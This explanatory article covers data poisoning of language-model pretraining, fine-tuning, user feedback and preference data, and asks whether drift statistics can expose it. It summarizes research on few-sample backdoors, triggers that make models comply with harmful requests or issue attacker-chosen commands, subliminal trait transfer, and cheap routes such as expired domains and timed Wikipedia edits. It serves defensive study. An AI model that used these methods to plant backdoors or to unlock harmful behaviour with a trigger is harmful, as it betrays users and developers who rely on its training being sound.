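# Data poisoning of training and feedback data, and whether distribution-drift statistics can reveal it

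## Poisoned data, ordinary drift and the inference log

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters records so that the model learns what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead a program that writes signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware scanners, image classifiers and language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* is the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its terms are the ones most security teams will meet.

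A company that runs a model usually keeps an inference log, a record of the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes with users' ratings. Many teams monitor this log for drift, a change in the data's distribution over time that can happen without an attacker. They compare recent records with earlier data, called the reference window, and summarize the difference as a single number. Two common measures are the population stability index (PSI) and KL divergence, which are both zero when the two distributions match.

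Some teams also hope to detect poisoning from a jump in either number. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, lists drift monitoring among the protections in its guidance on data poisoning, along with data validation, version control and the ability to roll back a model.

### The path of the data

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, goes through several rounds of training, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. Developers scrape this text from many places because they need so much of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller set of example requests with good answers.

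Preference data comes next. It records which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. Once the first model is in use, the inference log records the requests it receives and the answers it gives. Some companies also use this log as training data.

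| Stage | Data | Where an attacker can write | In the inference log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text and other large collections | Web pages, lapsed domains, public wikis | No |
| Fine-tuning | Example requests with good answers | Example sets from outside contributors | No |
| Preference data | Comparisons between answers | The judgements of hired or volunteer raters | No |
| Deployment | Requests, answers, ratings | Requests and ratings | Yes |
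| Retraining | Records selected from the log | The same requests and ratings, one step later | Yes, before selection |

The early stages are open to poisoning because the developer rarely owns the data. Six government agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe two ways an attacker can exploit this (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025). Some public data sets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and change what later downloaders receive from it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text at known times, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before a snapshot, too late for other editors to repair it. The agencies list poisoned data as a risk from collection onwards, but drift only from deployment.

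A drift monitor checks the data at the end of this path. AWS advises teams to build a baseline from the training data, or from a representative part of it that performed well in validation, and then compare production data against it. Training data can therefore enter the comparison, but as the baseline rather than as the data being checked.

### A support assistant that learns from its own log

A hypothetical company runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model and logs 1 million requests a month. Each record holds the customer's request, the assistant's answer and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down the customer left. Once a month the company fine-tunes the assistant on the answers with a thumbs-up.

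NIST's taxonomy treats the ability to send requests to a model ("query access") and the ability to change its training data as separate capabilities. At this company, anyone with query access also gains some ability to change the training data. An attacker with a few customer accounts writes the requests and the ratings, and can considerably influence the assistant's answers by choosing the requests well.

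The poisoned share, ε, is the fraction of records in a data set or log that the attacker supplied or altered, and it can differ between the log and the fine-tuning set. Suppose the attacker's accounts send 1,000 of the 1,000,000 requests logged in a month and give every answer a thumbs-up. In the log, ε is 0.1%. If the fine-tuning set consists of the 50,000 answers that received a thumbs-up that month, including the attacker's, ε in that set is 2%, twenty times as high. The drift monitor works on the log, where the share is smaller.

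Loops of this kind have already cost companies something. Vassilev and colleagues regard poisoning as hard to carry out in practice, since it takes some control over training, yet they list three documented cases, and in all of them the system kept learning from what the public sent in:

- Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours and Microsoft took it down.
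- At about the same time attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to poison Gmail's spam filter, so that their later malicious mail would pass.
- On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified the family.

None of these systems was a large language model, so the cases are weak evidence about how easy it would be to poison a modern assistant. They do show that people try to poison systems, and that they wait until after release to do it.

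A fourth case, from research, bears more directly on drift. Detectors that guard industrial control systems often retrain on data from the running plant, because the plant's normal signals drift over time. An attacker can exploit this retraining by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors while it happens, so that the detector later overlooks the real attack. The six agencies advise that user feedback that goes back into a model needs the same security as any other training data.

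### Three aims of poisoning

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the property of the system the attacker wants to break. Attacks on availability stop people from getting useful service, and attacks on integrity make the system produce what the attacker wants. Poisoning can do either, and researchers distinguish three aims for it.

An availability attack makes the model worse in general. In an early example from 2008, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. A spam filter trained on these messages learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate email. A cruder method is label flipping, where the attacker attaches wrong labels to training examples. It may require changing a large share of the data to work. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy because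 the damage is broad.

A targeted attack changes the model's output only on chosen inputs or topics. In the support example, the assistant might handle everything correctly except questions about one warranty, where it tells customers they have no claim. An attacker who controls the labels needs only a handful of mislabeled examples, so researchers mostly study the harder "clean-label" setting, in which someone else assigns the labels. A targeted attack can also aim at a whole subpopulation, such as all customers with one product, and larger groups require more poisoned records. The taxonomy calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

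A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. Gu and colleagues published the first one in 2017. They added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that stops the model from refusing requests that include it. Backdoors are unusual in that the attacker has to act twice, first by altering the training data and then by getting the trigger sent to the deployed model.

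The distinction between the last two is less strict in the literature than in these definitions. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues give as an example of targeted poisoning a model that produces bad summaries whenever a request contains a certain trigger word, which is a backdoor by the definitions above. The difference matters to anyone who reads logs, because a trigger has to appear in the text of a request, while a targeted attack without one needs nothing unusual from the customer.

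### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Prompt injection happens after training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the attack succeeds because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (direct injection) or put them in a web page or document that the model will fetch for someone else (indirect injection).

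Adversarial examples also target a finished model, and again leave it unchanged. They are inputs with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause the model to produce a wrong output. In model poisoning, the attacker edits the model's parameters directly and may, for instance, publish the doctored model for others to build on. This can happen even if every training record is accurate.

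The term "poisoning" is used inconsistently. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents in a company database and give them to the model along with the question. Planting a false document in that database is called "knowledge base poisoning", but the NIST taxonomy classifies it as indirect prompt injection. That seems right, because no training takes place. At the support company, however, prompt injection can lead to data poisoning. If a customer uses prompt injection to extract a bad answer and then gives it a thumbs-up, the next monthly fine-tune includes that answer.

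### Drift without an attacker

Write x for an input and y for the right output. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe a stream of data by its joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each input together with its right output. The stream drifts when p(x, y) changes over time. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

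p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is how often each input arrives, and the second is how likely each output is to be correct for that input. Either can change without the other.

In covariate drift, only p(x) changes. For example, the support company launches a new router, and questions about setting up routers rise from 2% of requests to 15%, but the right answer to each question stays the same. Korycki and Krawczyk call this "virtual" drift and warn that it can set off false alarms and costly retraining even though the old model may still be fine.

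In concept drift, p(y | x) changes. Suppose the company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. Customers still ask, in the same words and just as often, whether they can return something after three weeks, but the right answer has changed from yes to no. Korycki and Krawczyk call this "real" drift, and p(x) may or may not change with it.

In the second case, the log holds x and the assistant's answer, which equals y only when the assistant is right. If nobody updates the assistant after the policy change, it keeps telling customers yes, and the log looks much as it did the month before, except perhaps for more thumbs-down ratings.

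Drift also comes at different speeds. In sudden drift one distribution replaces another at a single point, as when the new return policy takes effect on the first of the month. In incremental drift the old distribution D₀ blends into the new one D₁ between times t₁ and t₂, so that the j-th record comes from

(1 − αⱼ) · D₀ + αⱼ · D₁, where αⱼ = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 as the change proceeds. Korycki and Krawczyk reserve "gradual" for another pattern, in which records switch back and forth between the two distributions and the old one appears less and less often.

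Official guidance is less exact. NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK define data drift as a change in the statistical properties of the input data, which on its face covers only p(x). Their list of causes includes a data field that changes from miles to kilometres and a type of malware new to the scanner, but also a case of concept drift, in which a company merger changes what the same pattern of file access indicates.

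### The argument behind the hope

For a jump in PSI or KL divergence to expose poisoning, three things have to be true:

1. Poisoning changes what the inference log records.
2. The change is large enough for PSI or KL divergence to register.
3. Ordinary drift does not look the same.

The first two determine whether an alarm goes off. If either fails, the index can stay flat while the model learns from poisoned data, so a flat index should not reassure the team. The third determines whether an alarm is useful evidence of an attack, because product launches and policy changes will also set off alarms.

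Hardly anyone defends all three premises in print, and the published advice is more modest. The AWS guidance makes drift monitoring one measure among several. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for security reviews, has reviewers ask what telemetry would reveal "a skew in the quality of your training data". That question is about the training set, so a team that answers it with a chart of last month's requests needs premise 1 to justify using request data instead.

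The six agencies openly advocate premise 3. Their rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model. Korycki and Krawczyk take nearly the opposite position. They argue that an attacker can inject false data that imitates drift, and that the drift detectors in use when they wrote could not tell the imitation from real drift.

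## Poisoned documents and examples in pretraining and fine-tuning

A small share of poisoned data is hard to detect with any statistic, so it matters how much poison an attack needs. Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. In a 2024 pretraining experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model that trains on 260 billion. Under this assumption, larger models require more poison, so the largest models looked safest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, finding that a simple backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned documents however large the data set is.

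### Why a few examples can be enough

A language model is trained in many small steps. Each step compares the model's predictions for a batch of text with the words that actually follow, then adjusts the parameters to make those words slightly more likely. A common word such as "refund" appears in many sentences with different continuations, so the adjustments go in many directions. A few hundred unusual documents would hardly change what the model writes after it. But if a trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, there are no clean examples to offset them, and training on them consistently shifts the parameters in the same direction.

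The model's other behaviour survives because the clean examples keep correcting it. The attacker's examples have to be consistent with each other, because if the trigger came before German in one document and before gibberish in the next, the corrections would partly cancel and the model would learn neither well.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72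 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally. This behaviour was of little use to anyone, but the team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after a model has learned to refuse.

They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

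exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the team compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since an increase that large means the text is noticeably degraded.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of a small corpus and a large one:

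| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the attack works equally well throughout. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes, once they had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

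The team then checked the result on a second backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success, and the share hardly mattered. The model needed more poisoned examples only when many were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters, and a crowded batch delivers many examples in a single update. In a real attack, poisoned examples would probably be spread too thinly for this to matter.

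Fine-tuning gave the same picture. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refuses. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also planted the language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. For k poisoned examples among n, they fitted the curve

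success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k).

As k grows, the exponent 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. The size of the data set has very little effect. By this formula, 80% success takes only about five more poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 than in a set of 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit the same points, so there is little reason to trust the exact form.

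"Near-constant" also describes only what happens when the data set grows and everything else stays fixed. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. An attacker who does not know the developer's settings therefore cannot know exactly how many poisoned examples are needed.

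At the support company, 90 records would be 0.18% of a 50,000-record fine-tuning set and 0.009% of a log of a million requests. The comparison overstates the attacker's control, because Souly and colleagues wrote both the request and the response in every poisoned example, while a customer writes only the request and the rating.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold for a different backdoor in fine-tuning. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, and it made little difference whether the set held 1,000 or 10,000 examples or whether the model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. This supports the main finding, though over a narrower range of set sizes.

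### Why the count matters more than the share

Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken what the model has learned about it. Earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues also suggests that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening that does occur. Neither point is proof, but together they explain why the number of poisoned documents needed could stay flat while the corpus grows twentyfold.

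General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a twin that had only clean data. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a.

By a standard argument, the exponent a should equal 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss (the quantity that training reduces), where the loss is flat. A share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. In the actual models, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues show that heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal, could produce such exponents, but they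 did not test any backdoor.

An availability attack on a web-sized corpus therefore has to poison a substantial fraction of it, while a backdoor needs only a few hundred documents, so its poisoned fraction ε approaches zero as the corpus grows. This is awkward for the defender because ordinary accuracy tests already tend to catch the attacks with a large ε.

### Whether a backdoor lasts

Developers train a model further after pretraining, and this can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they did not claim a clear pattern. In Llama, where they had placed the poison at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

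They also trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples reduced the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and the Pythia backdoor almost vanished. This test favoured the defender, because the examples directly targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know about a backdoor has to rely on general safety training, which may not cover it.

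Souly and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They tested only a few simple backdoors, pretrained models no larger than 13 billion parameters, and did not put those models through realistic post-training, the rounds of training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. More complicated behaviours might need more poisoned examples. Applying the result to models many times larger is extrapolation, although the trend gives no reason to expect that it would stop holding.

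Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied how post-training affects a backdoor planted during pretraining. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, which is more serious than making a model produce gibberish.

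The backdoor survived. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and ordinary text as the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%, so persistence depends heavily on details such as the trigger. Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single attempt, although an agent with many users does give an attacker many attempts.

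The models otherwise looked normal. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text and varied the poisoned share, so they did not test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the amount of text grows. Poisoning still had some success at their lowest share, 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used.

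### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a poisoning attack depends on extra clean data, so the number of poisoned examples is not all that matters. They told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that contained the name, and kept to English for everyone else.

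Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a stripped-down version fits in a few lines. Suppose the strength of the trait is a·u + b·v, where u and v measure how prominent the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) are in an example, and a and b are learned weights. Every poisoned example contains both, so training only demands that

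a·u + b·v = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Regularization, a standard penalty on large weights, selects the pair with the smallest a² + b², and the trigger's part is then

b·v = v² / (u² + v²).

If the task is three times as prominent as the trigger, the trigger accounts for only a tenth of the trait. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so they push the task's contribution, a·u, towards 0, and the trigger has to account for the whole trait. In an ordinary conversation that mentions the name but involves no numbers, only the trigger's contribution, b·v, remains, and the backdoor works.

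The effect also occurred in a small classifier of handwritten digits, not only with lists of numbers. Training on 500 mislabeled images with a trigger patch made the classifier assign 9.8% of patched test digits to the wrong class the team had chosen. Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding unrelated clean data did not produce the effect, and the attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

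These results conflict less than they might seem to with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data already included contrasting examples. Each harmful request with a trigger and a harmful answer was matched by one without the trigger and with a refusal. The number of poisoned examples seems to determine whether an attack works when the rest of the data supplies enough contrast, as a large and varied corpus usually would. A team that fine-tunes a test model only on suspicious records to see what they do could find no effect, then mix the same records into a dataset where they do have one.

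### How poison gets into the data

The two routes in the six agencies' guidance, lapsed domains and timed Wikipedia edits, come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper examined what it would cost an attacker to change the training data, which most earlier papers had assumed was possible.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten data sets that consist of web addresses, mostly of images with captions. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. Older data sets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were vulnerable from release. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains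 that cost less than $1,000 in total.

The team bought six expired domains from each set and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded the sets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but served error messages instead. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

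To poison a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker has to know when it will reach a particular page. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order, so the timing was roughly predictable. Carlini and colleagues combined the error in that prediction with the time editors usually took to undo bad edits. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

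No attacker could poison as many articles as these percentages imply, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. Carlini and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone would reach such rates. Choosing the best timing with hindsight also raised their estimate, while allowing the attacker only one attempt per article lowered it. But an attacker who needs 250 documents needs only a tiny fraction of the 6.5%, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far too high.

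Some of this has since been fixed. By the paper's 2024 revision, the maintainers of six of the data sets had published a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the image does, and the most popular download tool could check it. However, this check also rejects many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Three newer data sets appeared in 2023 without hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem, and Carlini and colleagues suggested that it copy pages in random order or hold each snapshot back until editors have reviewed it. The six agencies still described both routes as risks in 2025.

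Text from the open web has no trusted original to compare with. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, has neither fingerprints from a clean first copy nor editors who undo bad changes. Developers do filter such text for quality and remove duplicates, but Carlini and colleagues stop when the poison reaches the data set, and Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues start with poison already in the final corpus, so none of them tests whether poison survives those steps. A decent filter would probably remove documents full of random tokens, but it might let through documents that read like ordinary prose.

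### Poison that looks clean

Mislabeled examples are the easiest kind of poison for an inspector to notice. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to tweets that really are harmless, so every label is correct, but the model may still come to associate the trigger with "no hate speech".

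Clean-label backdoors are harder to implant. The model can already predict "no hate speech" from the content of a harmless tweet, so it learns little about the trigger. *HalluProbe* (2026) also describes these backdoors as generally weaker, but hard to catch with checks that look for wrong or unusual labels.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, goes further because nothing in the training examples bears on the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a teacher model passing traits to a student "through semantically unrelated outputs". *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that a student trained on the teacher's number sequences or code picks up the trait even after filtering, and a judge model can also pass on a trait through the scores it gives. In the example of the German number lists, Clarke and colleagues kept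 only answers that were lists of integers in the requested format, so an inspector could have read all 5,000 and found no German.

A backdoor can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher's backdoor involved names and French, and the number sequences for the student contained neither. But the students in those experiments always remained weaker than their teachers.

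In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, giving one copy of a model a trait changes its parameters, which slightly changes all its outputs, including the numbers it writes. When a second copy of the same model trains to reproduce those numbers, its parameters move in a similar direction and it acquires the trait. If this explanation is right, the transfer should fail between models that began from different random parameters, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues did find such failures.

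Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share their starting parameters for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because otherwise the same small quirks in the data don't point to the same trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models that shared neither starting parameters nor training text, and even between models of different sizes and architectures. If that result holds up, shared starting parameters are not strictly required. However, the result comes from base models, which have had only pretraining, and may not carry over to chat models. Transfer also sometimes worked from one model to another but not in reverse.

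Other conditions for failure are less contested. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, and so does paraphrasing the text, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The 5,000 German lists also had no effect without clean lists alongside them.

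The practical obstacle for an attacker is getting the developer to train on a particular model's output. One way would be to publish a set of synthetic examples, since many companies fine-tune the same few open models, which an attacker can also download. The evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is an open attempt to sabotage AI models by getting AI companies' web crawlers to collect poisoned training data. According to Futurism, a source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Futurism says only that the project could do damage "in theory", if it became large enough. The project is an availability attack, meaning that it aims to make models malfunction in general. Futurism's caution is justified because the results of Halder and colleagues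 suggest that the damage from such an attack would depend on the poisoned data's share of all the training text.

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper, is much larger and harder to judge. The American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year, according to Sadeghi, who led research on the network at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, members of that project call the practice "LLM grooming" and write of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, considers such an intent almost certain.

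In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. This does not establish that the network poisoned their training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat a page they were never trained on. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than 24 hours later. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page from the web, since a day is too short for companies to have retrained their models on it.

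In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming and similarly attributed the Pravda citations to gaps in the available information. When few reliable pages cover a topic, a search is more likely to turn up a Kremlin-linked page.

DFRLab's April 2026 audit comes closer to showing an effect on training. It found pages from the network in Common Crawl and what it calls "further signs" that models had ingested them. The pages' presence shows that the material can reach a common source of training data, but not that developers kept it after filtering or that it changed any model's answers. Such a change is at least plausible. AIhub describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a data set's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful errors, yet did as well as clean models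 on standard medical benchmarks.

Testing chatbots with web search switched off would separate the effects of training from those of retrieval, but it would not show whether a claim came from the network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard found that the network writes nothing of its own and copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A model that repeats one of the network's claims may have learned it from those sources instead.

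## Poisoned ratings and preference data

A hired rater, or a customer who clicks the thumbs-up button, can poison preference data just by judging answers the model wrote. An attacker who poisons web pages or fine-tuning examples, by contrast, usually has to write the text the model learns from.

### How ratings become behaviour

The usual way to train on preferences, with a reward model in between, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each preference pair (x, y⁺, y⁻) consists of a request x, the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The reward model gives each answer a score r(x, y). A formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

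P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the pairwise loss,

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

The language model then practises against the reward model. It writes answers to a set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability before this stage, PPO tries to maximize the average of

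r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, the same measure that drift monitors apply to data. The KL term limits how far the new model moves from the old one, and β sets the strength of that limit.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The PPO objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the score gives

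r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

In the pairwise loss, the last term cancels because both answers respond to the same request. What remains is a loss for the language model itself:

L = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))).

DPO therefore trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, and the model writes no new answers along the way.

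### Where a false label acts

A false label swaps y⁺ and y⁻. In DPO the swap directly affects the language model's loss, whereas in RLHF it affects the reward model's loss and reaches the language model only later, through the reward model's scores.

A false label affects that loss in the same way in both methods. Let m be the margin by which the model being trained favours the better answer, which is the quantity inside σ when the label is honest. An honest label pushes m up with strength 1 − σ(m), and a false one pushes it down with strength σ(m). If m is 3, these strengths are about 0.05 and 0.95. The model learns little from examples it already gets right, so one false label can offset many honest ones.

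Honest labels on similar requests push back. Suppose a share q of the comparisons on one kind of request are false, and nothing in the requests distinguishes them from the honest ones. The pushes balance when

(1 − q) · (1 − σ(m)) = q · σ(m), which gives σ(m) = 1 − q.

When 5% of the labels are false, the model still gives the better answer a 95% probability of being preferred. An attacker must falsify more than half of the labels to reverse the preference.

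A trigger gets around this, as it does in pretraining, because q is 100% among the requests that contain the trigger, however small the attacker's share of the whole data set. A topic that few honest people rate gives the attacker a similar advantage. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real models generalize between similar requests, but it helps explain why the shares in the experiments below range from 0.5% to 50%.

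### A backdoor in the reward model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as a rater. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the model to obey any request that contains the word but still refuse other harmful requests.

They simulated this on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, with about 42,500 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer is less harmful. They added the trigger to randomly selected requests and swapped the labels. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model then scored the harmless answer above the harmful one.

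| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

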